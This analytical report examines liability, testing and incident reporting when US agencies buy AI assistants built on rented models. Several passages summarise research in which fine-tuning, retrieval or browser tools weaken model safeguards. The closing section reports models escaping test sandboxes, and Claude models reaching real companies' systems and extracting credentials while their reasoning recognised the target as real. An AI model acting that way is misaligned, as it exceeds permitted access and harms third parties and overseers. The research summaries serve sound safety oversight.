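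GSA's *USAi System Rules of Behavior* leave most of the responsibility with users. They must consult benchmarks to find the right model for their purpose, try several, verify important output independently and take ownership of any work that includes it. This is close to providing the models "as is," though the rules don't use that phrase. Approval of the platform doesn't cover everything built on it, and within GSA's own version of USAi, each tool that connects through the API needs approval for its own use, according to GSA's *Privacy Impact Assessment*.

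These rules would make it hard for an integrator to claim that the government had vouched for a model. Under the Justice Department's *Civil Resource Manual 88. Warranties*, an implied warranty of fact requires that the government assured the contractor of something, intended to relieve the contractor of checking it, and was wrong. GSA, however, tells users to check the models themselves. *Spearin* gives the integrator a better argument if its contract names one model on the platform and allows no other. An instruction to verify the model's suitability would then resemble the instruction in *Spearin* to check the dry-dock plans, which did not defeat the warranty. If the contract says only "use USAi," the integrator has chosen among the platform's models, and the agency can cite that choice in its defense.

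The integrator would also have trouble proving what went wrong. USAi's vendors cannot see prompts or responses, so a developer could not notice the wrong orders. An agency's administrators can see the logs for a limited time before the system automatically deletes them. An integrator that suspects a change in the model therefore needs its own record of the assistant's prompts and the model's responses. Whitman describes a console on which agencies can run standard tests and compare models side by side. A contract could require the agency to use the console after each model change and share the results.

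Some of these terms may change. The free trial is over, and GSA is preparing a paid shared service, according to GSA's *Partnerships*. An agency that pays for the service might demand firmer promises, such as notice before GSA replaces a model.

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform, is larger but gives an integrator less to rely on. The War Department (2025) launched it in December 2025. eWeek's *Pentagon Adds ChatGPT Mil and Grok to Its Secure AI Platform* reported that it had more than 1.7 million users when ChatGPT and Grok joined. Its full terms do not appear to be public. According to the Air Force Materiel Command, the tool reminds users to double-check everything it provides, and OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* describes safeguards in both the models and the platform. Neither statement is a promise that a model suits a particular contract.

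In Military Times' *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (2026), a defense official informally recommends Gemini for search and ChatGPT for work that involves more text. An integrator would have a weak claim if it relied on that remark. The Justice Department's manual requires a statement of fact or a promise that relates to performance under the contract, and the official was talking to a reporter about the platform in general.

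When the agency supplies the model, the integrator usually has no contract with the developer. It therefore cannot claim even the capped $400,000 that it might have recovered as a customer, and it has no subcontract to put flow-down clauses in. The government may have a direct contract with the developer. The Treasury Department, for instance, said in a notice that it planned a 2026 purchase mainly to establish such contracts with developers of frontier models. With such a contract, the agency in the example could pursue the developer, within the terms of their agreement, for a loss that a bad update caused.

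If the agency's contract required one version of the model, the agency's platform replaced it without notice, and the integrator could show that the replacement caused the wrong orders, the agency would probably bear the $3 million loss. If the contract instead let the integrator choose any model on the platform and warned that models would change, the integrator would probably bear the loss, because it would have promised to cope with changes.

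### The agency names the model

An agency can also name a model in the contract and leave the integrator to buy it. Decisions about named suppliers mostly favor the government, because a prime contractor is normally responsible for a capable supplier, even one the government chose. In the case Bradley discusses, the contract required the manufacturer's own technical representative to take part in the work, and the contractor went ahead without one. PubK's *The Contract Mandates a Sole-Source Subcontractor*, apparently about the same case, reports that the contractor argued that the required representative was the government's agent. The Armed Services Board rejected that argument.

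The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts gave a reason for this rule in *General Ship Corp. v. United States* (1986). The prime contractor knows who the subcontractor will be when it bids, and it can write whatever protection it needs into the subcontract. An integrator has a harder time getting that protection from a developer, especially once the agency has named the model, because the integrator then loses its best threat, which is to use another developer. The integrator can still raise its price or decline to bid, so the court's reasoning still partly applies.

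Contractors do better when the dispute is about a product. *Section 1.8 Owner's Implied Warranty for Plans and Specifications*, a guide to construction law, explains that *Spearin* can apply when an owner specifies equipment or material by brand and model number. Its examples include a case about the brick Indiana University chose for a building's exterior. The contractor still has to use the product correctly. According to Cohen Seglias' *Implied Warranty in Specifications*, the government promises that a detailed design will produce an acceptable result if the contractor follows it properly.

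The protection can disappear if the contract permits an alternative. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE 2021) describes a case decided under Pennsylvania precedent in which a public authority named a product but allowed "an approved equal." The court treated this as a performance specification, so the contractor, Cummins, could not pass the repair costs back to the authority. State cases do not bind the federal boards, but the reasoning is similar to the Federal Circuit's, which emphasizes the contractor's discretion. An integrator whose contract specifies "Model X or equal" should therefore expect to answer for Model X as if it had freely chosen it.

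A hosted model is hard to place in either line of cases. A brick stays the same after delivery, so a court can ask whether the owner picked a bad product. A hosted model is a product when the agency names it, but it then becomes an ongoing service because the developer can keep changing it. If no instructions could make the named version meet the contract's limit on wrong orders, the agency chose an inadequate product, and the integrator has a strong *Spearin* argument. If the named version worked well until the developer replaced it, the failure looks more like poor performance by a named supplier, and the integrator will probably bear the loss.

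The agency could reduce this uncertainty by naming a dated version and stating what happens when the developer retires it. "Model X, March release" is more definite than "Model X," and a requirement to use that release whatever happens is close to a pure design specification. The agency may not want to make the promise this implies, because if the developer withdrew the March release halfway through the contract, the integrator could stop work on the assistant and ask for a new instruction, with more time and money to carry it out.

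### The integrator picks the model

If the integrator picks the model, the agency can specify just the result it wants, such as no more than five wrong orders in a thousand. This is a performance specification, and the government makes no warranty about the model.

In the 1990s the Pentagon took this approach much further under the name "total system performance responsibility." The prime contractor answered for the entire system's performance, including the integration of its parts, and officials gave up much of their detailed oversight. Supporters expected the contractor to work faster and more cheaply without officials questioning each decision. The government would also have one firm to hold responsible when parts from different suppliers failed to work together.

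The Air Force used this arrangement for the Space-Based Infrared System, or SBIRS, a set of satellites that detect missile launches. It awarded the contract to Lockheed Martin in 1996, and by late 2001 it expected costs to grow by more than $2 billion. GAO's 2003 review reported that an independent team had found that the program entered detailed design too early, the people running it had not properly understood how its requirements translated into engineering, and management had broken down. The Air Force removed total system performance responsibility from the contract in 2002 and took back more authority over decisions. A Pentagon task force led by the aerospace executive Tom Young found in 2003 that the government had lost much of its ability to manage space programs.

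SBIRS does not isolate the effect of the arrangement, because the program began with immature designs and optimistic estimates that would have caused trouble under any contract. Its problems also continued long after 2002, and the first of its main satellites reached orbit only in 2011, about nine years late. The reviews do support the narrower conclusion that making one contractor responsible for everything did not make that contractor able to deliver, and that reduced oversight left officials less able to anticipate problems.

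An integrator that rents a model is in a weaker position than Lockheed Martin was. A contract that makes the integrator responsible for the whole assistant gives it good reason to choose the model carefully, but no more control over that model. The agency would benefit from keeping enough technical staff to judge the assistant's results itself.

If an agency names the model in a contract that also makes the integrator responsible for everything, the two terms conflict, and *Spearin* suggests that the specific choice of model would prevail over the general statement of responsibility. An agency that wants the integrator to answer for the model should let the integrator choose it, and should tell the integrator about any faults the agency has already found.

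## Who tests the model and who tests the finished system

An agency can warn an integrator only about faults that someone has already found. Finding faults takes testing, and the developer, the integrator and the agency can each run tests that the other two cannot.

Before anyone relies on a model, its developer can test it with its safeguards switched off, compare versions saved at different points in training, and examine its internal activity. These tests can show whether the model helps people build weapons, repeats private training data, or obeys instructions hidden in a document. But the developer can't test whether the model picks the right brake pad for one agency's trucks, because it doesn't have the parts catalogue or the integrator's instructions.

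The integrator can test the assembled assistant. It can replay thousands of questions with known answers from past orders, with the ordering tool connected to a dummy system. It can also change one thing at a time, such as the model version or the wording of an instruction, to find out what caused a fault. If it rents the model, it can observe only the model's inputs and outputs.

Only the agency knows how its staff will use the assistant. Clerks at one depot may use abbreviations that aren't in any catalogue, and a unit preparing to deploy may order six months of parts in a day. The agency can describe these conditions to the integrator, but some problems appear only in a trial with real staff. For example, a clerk may stop reading new orders after approving a thousand correct ones. GSA's clause for language models already lets an agency run its own automated tests on the system as its users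 have set it up.

### How integration changes a model

Experiments on safety behavior suggest that an integrator's additions often change the model's behavior, in which case the integrator cannot simply rely on the developer's test results.

The early evidence concerned fine-tuning, which is training a finished model further on new examples. In *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi and colleagues broke the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened the safeguards, but less.

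Later work found that fine-tuning a model on one subject can change its answers on others. For *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned open-weight models on bad advice about a single subject, such as medicine or personal finance. They then asked the models open-ended questions about other subjects and had another model grade the answers. Some of the fine-tuned models gave harmful or hostile answers up to 40 percent of the time, and almost all the answers were still coherent. An integrator that trains a model on past supply orders should therefore test more than how the model chooses parts. However, the experiment used deliberately harmful advice, so it does not show that a few mistaken orders in the training data would have the same effect.

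An integrator can change a model's behavior without training it. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (2025), An, Zhang and Dredze put more than 5,000 harmful questions to eleven models, with and without a system that retrieved related documents. Meta's Llama 3 8B gave unsafe answers 0.3 percent of the time without the documents and 9.2 percent with them. Models could give unsafe answers even when the documents were harmless. The supply assistant's link to a parts catalogue is this kind of retrieval system.

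Tools can have a similar effect. *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2025) used 100 harmful tasks to test models that controlled a web browser. Models that refused harmful requests in a chat window often attempted them when they had a browser. After people reworded the requests, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o attempted 98 of the 100 tasks, and one built on its o1-preview attempted 63.

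All of these experiments used models that are now old, and newer ones may hold up better. They also measured responses to harmful requests, whereas the supply assistant's problem is a mistake about a part number. Access to the catalogue presumably makes its orders far more accurate. Still, the experiments show that a developer's test result for the bare model can be wrong for the finished system, and that the same addition can improve one behavior while making another worse.

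### Hazard analysis for parts that somebody else made

Firms that build weapons have long had to analyze components they did not make. The main military standard for this work is MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012). The current edition includes a September 2023 change, which a standards catalogue lists as the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023). The standard may not last in this form, because the options before the Joint System Safety Standards Working Group included revising it, cancelling it and adopting civilian standards instead. The Department of the Air Force (2026) still cited MIL-STD-882E in a safety supplement dated May 1.

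A contractor has to follow the standard only if its contract requires it. The detailed analyses are numbered tasks, and each applies only if the contract names it. If the contract names none, the contractor must meet only the general requirements, which include identifying the hazards of the whole system and passing applicable requirements on to suppliers.

Under the 2012 text, Task 204 requires the contractor to analyze each component, expressly including commercial products and government-furnished equipment, for failures, timing errors and degraded performance. Task 205 covers the assembled system and the interfaces between its parts. The supply assistant failed at one of these interfaces when a new model misread instructions written for the old one. Both tasks treat the human operator as a component. The contractor must update both analyses as necessary after a design change.

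An integrator with these tasks in its contract would have to include the model in its analysis, even if another firm made it or the agency supplied it. This duty is separate from who pays for losses. If the agency required a particular model, the integrator might recover its losses under *Spearin*, but it would still have had to look for the model's hazards.

The integrator needs evidence from its suppliers to do this. Task 101 requires the contractor to define which hazard analyses, risk information and test data its suppliers must produce, and the contractor's record of hazards must include the suppliers' hazards. If another firm is developing the software separately, the contractor must obtain and use the output of each phase of that work. For a model, the equivalent would be a description of the training data, test results for the exact version, a list of known weaknesses and notice of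 changes. If the developer refuses to provide these, the integrator may have to rely on whatever test reports the developer publishes.

If the analysis finds a hazard that only the software's developer can fix, the contractor reports it to the government's program manager and asks that the developer be given suitable direction. This works when the government has contracts with both firms, which it does not in the supply-order example. Where applicable, the government's request for proposals must also include the technical data on commercial and government-furnished items that the contractor needs for the analysis. An agency that supplies a model would therefore be expected to hand over its own test results.

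The standard deals with "mishaps", meaning unintended death, injury, illness, or damage to equipment, property or the environment. Mistakenly ordering $3 million of useless parts is not clearly a mishap, but one could follow if a mechanic installed the wrong brake part.

The Department of Defense assesses most hazards by combining how severe a mishap would be with how likely it is. For software, the contractor instead combines severity with how much control the software has, because the probability that a software function will fail is "difficult at best" to determine. Suppose a wrong brake part could kill someone, and the assistant's choice informs a critical decision, but several independent checks would catch a mistake before anyone drove the truck. The standard then calls for analysis of the software's requirements, architecture and design, along with in-depth safety testing. If the software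 acted alone, without those checks, the standard would also call for analysis of the code.

The integrator can do this work on its own instructions and filters, but it cannot inspect the design of a rented model. The standard allows for missing analysis. In the brake example, the program would record the gap as a "serious" risk, and the program manager would have to document whether to pay for the analysis or prepare a formal request to accept the risk. The government can therefore still buy a system built on a closed model, but it has to accept in writing the risk from whatever nobody could check.

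The standard also ranks safety measures by effectiveness. Removing the hazard comes first, for example by not letting the assistant order brake parts. Design changes come next, followed by engineered features, such as a filter that rejects any part that does not fit the vehicle. Warning devices come fourth, and signs, procedures and training come last. The reminder on GenAI.mil to double-check everything belongs near the bottom of this list. For the most severe hazards, the standard advises against relying on procedures or training alone.

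An agency that buys an assistant on commercial terms might never invoke MIL-STD-882E, and the standard's full set of tasks would be excessive for ordering office supplies. The agency could still require one or two of the tasks for the riskiest orders. The limits on flow-down clauses for commercial suppliers do not seem to prevent this, because the agency would include the standard in the description of the work in the integrator's contract. The developer's cooperation would still have to be negotiated.

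### How many tests support an error rate

Under the standard, measured failure rates for hardware are preferable to verbal descriptions where good data exist. A contract for an AI assistant can also use measured rates, since the integrator can run the assistant on thousands of past orders. The lower the failure rate the integrator wants to promise, the more tests it needs to run.

Let *p* be the chance that the assistant gets an order wrong. The chance that it gets one order right is 1 − *p*, and the chance that it gets *n* independent orders right in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Suppose the integrator runs enough tests that

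(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

An assistant with an error rate of *p* or higher would then have at most a 5 percent chance of passing every test. If the assistant does pass them all, the integrator can say with 95 percent confidence that its error rate is below *p*. Taking logarithms gives

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*).

When *p* is small, *n* is roughly 3/*p*, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*. The table gives exact numbers and compares them with the example probability levels in an appendix to the standard.

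| Error rate to rule out | Tests needed with no errors | Place on the standard's example scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | Border between "probable" and "occasional" |
| 0.5% | 598 | Within "occasional" |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | Border between "occasional" and "remote" |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | Within "remote" |
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | 2,995,731 | Border between "remote" and "improbable" |

A clean record on 2,995 orders is good evidence, but the true error rate could still be just under 0.1 percent. If the assistant files 50,000 orders a year, that allows up to about 50 wrong ones. For a hazard that could kill someone, the agency may want a rate below one in a million, and few integrators have the three million past orders needed to test for that. An automatic check that blocks the dangerous order would usually be a better use of the money.

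Most real tests turn up some errors, which raises the number of orders that must be tested. The warranty considered earlier allows no more than 0.5 percent wrong orders in a test of 2,000. An assistant that makes ten mistakes just passes, but its true error rate could be as high as about 0.85 percent at the same level of confidence. To show that its true rate is below 0.5 percent, the assistant could make no more than four mistakes in the 2,000. The contract should therefore state whether the promise concerns the test score or the true error rate.

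The calculation also assumes that the test orders are independent. If the 2,995 orders contain only 300 different requests, each reworded about ten times, the test may be worth little more than 300 trials, which would support a rate of about 1 percent. Rerunning the same orders every night does not add independent trials either. An integrator can also spoil a test by correcting the instructions after each failure and retesting until every order passes, because the instructions may then work only for those orders. Keeping the test orders secret, as the agency does in that warranty, protects against this.

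After a model update, the test result no longer applies, because the tests measured the old model's error rate. The new rate may be lower, but the old tests are not evidence of that. In principle, changing the instructions or the catalogue has the same effect, even if the model stays the same. The integrator can reduce the work of retesting by running both versions on the same orders and having a clerk check only the orders on which they disagree. If the old version got all 2,995 right and the new one differs on 40, the clerk checks 40 answers instead of 2,995.

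A nightly run of 500 past orders is too small to support a claim that the error rate is 0.1 percent, but it can catch a large change. If an update raised the error rate to 1 percent, the run would have a 99 percent chance of containing at least one mistake. If the rate rose only to 0.1 percent, the chance would be about 39 percent.

A change in how the agency uses the assistant can invalidate the test result, even if nobody changes the assistant. Suppose the assistant gets 0.02 percent of office-supply orders and 0.8 percent of vehicle-part orders wrong. If nine orders in ten are for office supplies and the rest are for vehicle parts, the overall error rate is 0.098 percent, just within a limit of 0.1 percent. If the unit deploys and half its orders are for vehicle parts, the rate rises to 0.41 percent. The agency would know about the deployment first, so it makes sense for the contract to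 require the agency to tell the integrator about such changes. Separate limits for each type of order would also help, though each limit would need its own tests.

### What Congress has told the Pentagon to do

The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 also addresses these problems in two sections. Section 1533 covers assessing models and systems, and section 1513 covers their security. Neither specifies an error rate or the number of tests an integrator must run.

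*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) requires the Secretary of Defense to create a team from across the department, led by the head of its AI office, the CDAO. The team must write a standard framework for assessing AI models, with performance standards, testing procedures and requirements for documenting how a model was developed. These duties fall on the Pentagon and would affect a developer or integrator indirectly, for example when a contracting officer asked for the documentation.

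The Pentagon had to create the team by June 1, 2026, and must name lead offices for different uses of AI by January 1, 2027. The framework is due on June 1, 2027, and the Pentagon must finish assessing its "major" AI systems by January 1, 2028. The team will close at the end of 2030.

A system is major if it meets three conditions. It must be part of, or materially affect, an information system whose compromise would do serious harm. At least 500 people in the department must use it each year. It must also support military operations or the department's other work. The supply assistant might meet the first and third conditions, but it would not need an assessment with 40 users and probably would with 600. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, object that some of the most powerful systems may have only a few users. They also point out that the definition excludes systems in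 research or testing and that the act leaves the framework's standards almost entirely to the Pentagon.

They also consider the timetable slow, because developers release new models many times a year. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 gave the Pentagon 120 days to revise its purchasing procedures so it could adopt the most advanced models quickly. That period ended in early October, eight months before the framework is due. But Congress had a reason to allow more time, since a detailed standard written in a hurry could be out of date before anyone used it.

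The framework must also include time periods for validating models. The team could use this requirement to state how long an assessment remains valid and which changes end it sooner. Another provision lets the Pentagon rely on other agencies' assessments. That would save work on general questions, such as whether a model reveals private data. But another agency will have tested the model with different instructions and tools, so the Pentagon would be unwise to treat that agency's result as an assessment of the supply assistant.

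The Pentagon must brief Congress within 30 days of finishing each step, but the act does not require it to tell the public, so outsiders may not learn whether it met the June deadline. The evidence on staffing is discouraging. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, reported that the CDAO had problems with collaboration and staffing in its existing work on responsible AI. The Pentagon had counted 378 uses of AI by February. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that the office overseeing responsible use had filled three of its ten authorized positions at that time. The new team may still meet its deadlines, because it can also draw on staff from the military services.

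*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) puts more direct pressure on companies. It requires the Secretary to write a security framework against risks such as theft, tampering and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data used to train a model. The Secretary must then amend the DFARS, or take similar action, so that contractors follow the framework. Section 1512 concerns security policy for the AI systems the Pentagon uses. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists jailbreaks, which are inputs that defeat a model's safeguards, among the risks that policy must cover.

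The contractor rules in section 1513 will apply to any firm that has a contract "or other agreement" with the Pentagon to develop, deploy, store or host AI. That wording seems to include other transaction agreements. Read literally, the rules would cover the integrator in the supply-order example but not the developer, whose agreement is with the integrator. However, the act's definition of the covered technology includes a model's weights and training data.

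In *AI Supply Chain and Security*, the law firm Freshfields expects the requirements to apply far down the supply chain. It bases this on the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), the Pentagon's existing program for checking contractors' security, which the new framework is meant to extend. But section 1513 does not mention subcontracts, and any mandatory clause for commercial suppliers would have to satisfy section 1824.

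Section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework. Crowell's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) notes that the act required only a status update to Congress, by June 16, 2026, and that CMMC took years to complete. In July 2026 the Pentagon halted CMMC's second phase, which would have required outside certification, and began a 60-day review (Wakeman, *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review*, 2026). Contractors still had to assess themselves. By late October a task force had outlined short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). The Pentagon could use some other mechanism for AI security, but extending CMMC to AI is hard while the program is being rebuilt.

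Congress may add to these duties. A bipartisan Senate bill would have the Secretary create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). Even voluntary guidance on testing could be useful, because an agency could copy it into a contract.

### When changing a model makes a firm its developer

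An integrator that modifies a model takes over part of the developer's work. If it trains the model further on past orders, the developer's test results no longer apply to the model in use, and only the integrator can repeat the tests on the new version. The European Union's AI Act addresses when such a firm should also take over the developer's legal duties, with separate rules for finished systems and for models.

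Article 25 of the Act covers finished systems that count as "high-risk" because of their use, such as systems that sort job applications. The Act places most duties on the "provider", normally the firm that develops a system and sells it under its own name. Another firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its name on it, modifies it substantially, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, a firm that turned a general office chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants would have to test and document that tool as its provider.

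The original provider then loses that role for the changed system, but it must still cooperate with the new provider and supply the necessary information and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system. Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system and the firms that supply its components to agree in writing on the information and access the provider needs. An integrator in US defense contracting has to bargain for that kind of help. MIL-STD-882E requires the integrator to ask for the evidence but does not require a commercial developer to provide it.

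The Act has other duties for providers of general-purpose models, such as keeping technical documentation. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, suggested that a firm that modifies such a model should become a provider itself if the modification used more than one third of the computing power that went into training the original. If the firm cannot learn or estimate how much computing power the original took, it uses one third of a fixed threshold from the Commission's rules. A firm that becomes a provider this way has duties only for its modification, so it would document its new training data but not the original developer's.

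Very few integrators will reach this threshold. Suppose the supply assistant's integrator fine-tunes a model with 100 billion parameters on 100,000 past orders, each 1,000 tokens (word fragments) long. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so one pass through the orders takes about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations. If the original training took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵, more than 160,000 times what that pass takes.

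The main argument for the threshold is that it is simple. A firm can calculate whether it will cross the threshold before starting work, and a small company that adjusts a model's tone does not take on a model developer's paperwork. But computing power is a poor measure of how much a model's behavior has changed. Training on ten examples was enough to break GPT-3.5's safeguards, and the retrieval experiments involved no training at all. Article 25 fills part of this gap for high-risk systems because it applies according to the modified system's purpose. An assistant for ordering spare parts would usually not be high-risk, so its integrator could change the model's behavior considerably without taking on the duties of a model developer or those for high-risk systems.

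These rules would have little effect on defense contractors, because the AI Act excludes systems that firms sell or use exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. The exclusion would no longer cover the supply assistant if a hospital group in the EU bought the same product. If the developer sells its model in the EU, it also has to meet the EU's rules for general-purpose models, whatever an integrator later does with a copy. A US agency might therefore benefit from documentation that the developer prepared for European regulators, although the agency would have no right under the Act to demand it.

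Before the Commission issued its guidelines, *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) compared three ways for governments to deal with firms that modify models. Its definition of these firms is broader than the Commission's, covering those that add instructions and tools around a model as well as those that train it further. That includes the supply assistant's integrator, even if it never changes the model's weights.

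Governments could directly regulate firms that build on another firm's model, for instance by requiring them to test a modified model for new dangerous capabilities and report incidents. This would put the duty on the firm that made the change. But there are many such firms, some of them tiny, and a firm that only rents a model may lack the information to test it well.

Governments could instead require the original developer to limit what others can change. The developer has more money and knows the model better, and regulators would have far fewer firms to supervise. But the developer cannot foresee every modification, and might forbid useful ones to avoid liability. If it banned all fine-tuning, for example, the integrator could not train the model on supply orders. A developer that has released its weights would also find it hard to enforce any limit.

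The third option adds no new regulation. Governments would publish voluntary guidance or clarify how the law on negligence and other civil wrongs applies to firms that modify models. This would cost little, but Williams and colleagues doubt that it would be enough. They recommend guidance now, some duties on original developers when governments regulate them, and targeted duties on modifiers if they can still raise risks to an unacceptable level.

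That is a reasonable order for civilian regulators, who have to write rules for thousands of firms they don't deal with directly. A defense agency already has a contract with the integrator and can set a testing duty to fit the work. There is a useful precedent in US aviation, where a firm that makes a major change to a certified aircraft design generally needs a supplemental type certificate. The certificate covers the change and its effect on the original design, so the firm does not have to certify the whole aircraft again. An agency could similarly ask the integrator to test whatever its instructions, documents, tools or further training might have changed. The integrator would need the developer's results for the original version as a baseline. If the developer refused to provide them, the integrator would have to run those tests on the unmodified model as well.

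## Who reports an incident, to whom and how fast

Testing misses some faults, and an agency can respond to these only after someone notices and reports them. Standard clauses in defense contracts require contractors to report cyber incidents, safety hazards and defective parts, but an AI model can fail badly without triggering any of these duties. State and European AI laws also require developers to report some incidents, mostly ones much worse than $3 million of wrong orders.

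### Three duties in defense contracts

DFARS clause 252.204-7012 requires contractors to report cyber incidents. The overhaul moved the instructions for using the clause from Part 204 to Part 240 but kept the clause's number, and the Department of War's deviation contains a version of the clause dated June 2026. The published code still has the instructions in Part 204, where the legal blog MSLaw places them.

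The safety clause, 252.246-7003, also kept its number, and the text the Department of War has used since February 1, 2026 matches the published version, *Notification of Potential Safety Issues* (2023). For defective and counterfeit parts, the rewritten Part 46 in *FAR Overhaul* still prescribes FAR clause 52.246-26, *Reporting Nonconforming Items* (2024). Reports under that clause go to the Government-Industry Data Exchange Program (GIDEP), a database that agencies and contractors share.

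| | Cyber incidents (252.204-7012) | Potential safety issues (252.246-7003) | Nonconforming items (52.246-26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An incident that affects controlled defense information, a contractor's unclassified system that holds it, or support that the government has designated as operationally critical | Any nonconformance in a critical safety item, or a fault in a system or its parts that may cause death, serious injury, loss of a weapon system or more than $1 million in property damage | A counterfeit or suspected counterfeit item, or a major or critical defect in an item with more than one application |
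| Reporter | The contractor or subcontractor that discovers the incident | The prime contractor, including for its suppliers' items, and subcontractors that have the clause | The contractor that bought the item, and subcontractors that have the clause |
| Recipient | The Pentagon, through an online portal | The contracting officers who award and administer the contract; a subcontractor also tells the firm above it | GIDEP, and also the contracting officer if the item may be counterfeit |
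| Deadline | 72 hours after discovery | 72 hours after discovery or credible information, with written details within 5 working days | 60 days after the firm knows or has reason to suspect |
| Flow-down to commercial suppliers | Yes, if their work involves controlled information or critical support | Yes, for critical safety items, systems, parts integral to a system, and support services for these | No |

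Under the cyber clause, a subcontractor reports directly to the Pentagon, so the prime contractor cannot delay or soften the report. The reporting portal assigns the report a number, which the subcontractor must give to the firm above it as soon as practicable. The subcontractor does not have to share the report itself, so an integrator could learn that its developer had been breached without learning what the intruder took. The reporting firm must preserve images of the affected systems for at least 90 days in case the Pentagon asks to examine them.

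A developer that hosts its own model could find it hard to avoid this clause by arguing that it is not a subcontractor. Flow-down extends to "similar contractual instruments," and an integrator that uses an outside cloud provider to process controlled defense information must ensure that the provider follows the reporting rules. If the supply assistant's parts catalogue includes controlled engineering drawings, and the assistant sends excerpts to a model on the developer's computers, the developer would have to report a break-in there within 72 hours. The clause may not apply if the assistant sends only ordinary part numbers and quantities. The Pentagon also leaves the clause out of contracts solely for off-the-shelf commercial items.

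The safety clause relies more on the prime contractor, which must give notice of a hazard even if it comes from a supplier's part, and must help the government talk directly to that supplier when necessary. This second duty would be useful in a dispute over a model, because officials have often avoided direct contact with subcontractors for fear of becoming liable. The 72 hours start when the contractor has credible information, meaning enough to support a reasonable belief, so the contractor can't wait for an investigation to end.

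GIDEP, by contrast, is meant to warn other buyers. If one manufacturer's faulty valve goes into both ships and aircraft, a shipbuilder's report can reach the aircraft builder before its own valves fail. According to the rule's explanation in the Federal Register (2019), sharing such knowledge reduces the risk of bad items entering the supply chain. Contractors whose contracts include the clause must check GIDEP for reports as well as submit them. They need not report an ordinary defect if they can confirm that the firm where it arose released the item to only one customer.

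A foundation model has more applications and customers than almost any valve, so a shared warning system like the Government-Industry Data Exchange Program (GIDEP) would suit it well. But contracting officers cannot put the GIDEP clause in purchases made under the commercial rules, and contractors cannot pass it to commercial suppliers. The proposed rule covered commercial items, but the Department of Defense and the other agencies that wrote it exempted them in response to public comments.

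### Failures that none of the clauses cover

In the supply-order example, the developer's update made the model misread the integrator's instructions, and the warehouse received parts that the agency did not need. The cyber clause would probably not require a report, because nobody broke into a computer, and the GIDEP clause probably would not, because the parts were genuine and worked. The safety clause would not either, because money wasted on unneeded parts is not property damage.

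Slightly different facts would change the answer. If the assistant attached a controlled drawing to an order and sent it to an unapproved supplier, the integrator would probably have to report a cyber incident, because the cyber clause's definition of a compromise includes unintentional disclosure. If the assistant ordered brake parts that fit a truck but could not stop it safely, the integrator might have to report a safety issue. The safety clause applies to logistics support for military systems as well as to hardware, but the integrator could dispute whether a wrong order is a "deficiency" in a system it services.

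The cyber clause probably doesn't cover the wrong orders themselves, though an official could argue that it does. The clause defines a cyber incident as actions taken through computer networks that have an actual or potentially adverse effect on a system or the information in it. That definition doesn't mention an attacker, and a false order arguably harms the information in the agency's records. But reading it this broadly would turn almost any software error into a cyber incident, and the duties that follow a report, such as preserving disk images and handing over malicious software, suggest that the drafters had security breaches in mind. Even on the broad reading, the error would have to affect controlled information, a system that holds it, or designated critical support.

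The 90-day preservation duty would also help investigate a model failure, but it applies only after a cyber incident. After an ordinary model failure, the agency's platform or the integrator might delete the prompts and responses on its usual schedule, before anyone works out what went wrong.

### Who can see the fault

The integrator or the agency usually holds the logs that link a particular request to a wrong order. The developer may be unable to see the request or the order, especially if another firm hosts the model or the contract bars the developer from reading customers' data. But only the developer is likely to hear from many customers at once.

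Suppose the assistant files 10,000 orders a month and normally gets ten wrong. After an update, it gets 15 wrong. If errors occur independently, a month with 15 or more would happen by chance about once a year even without a change in the model, so the integrator might reasonably do nothing. If 100 similar customers reported their errors to the developer, the total would rise from about 1,000 to about 1,500. That total would normally vary by chance by only about 30 in either direction, so the developer could be nearly certain that something had changed. The developer can make this comparison only if customers send it their error counts, and customers can learn the result only if the developer tells them.

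Anthropic's disclosures in 2026 show how long a failure can go unnoticed even when the developer has the records. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic then reviewed about 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs. On July 30, it announced in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had reached the internet and gained unauthorized access to three organizations' real systems.

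The prompts had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access but, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the environment connected. TechSpot identified the partner as the firm Irregular and reported that one model, Claude Opus 4.7, extracted credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of production data. The model attempted the same exercise four times, and Forkast reported that in every run its written reasoning identified the target as a real company.

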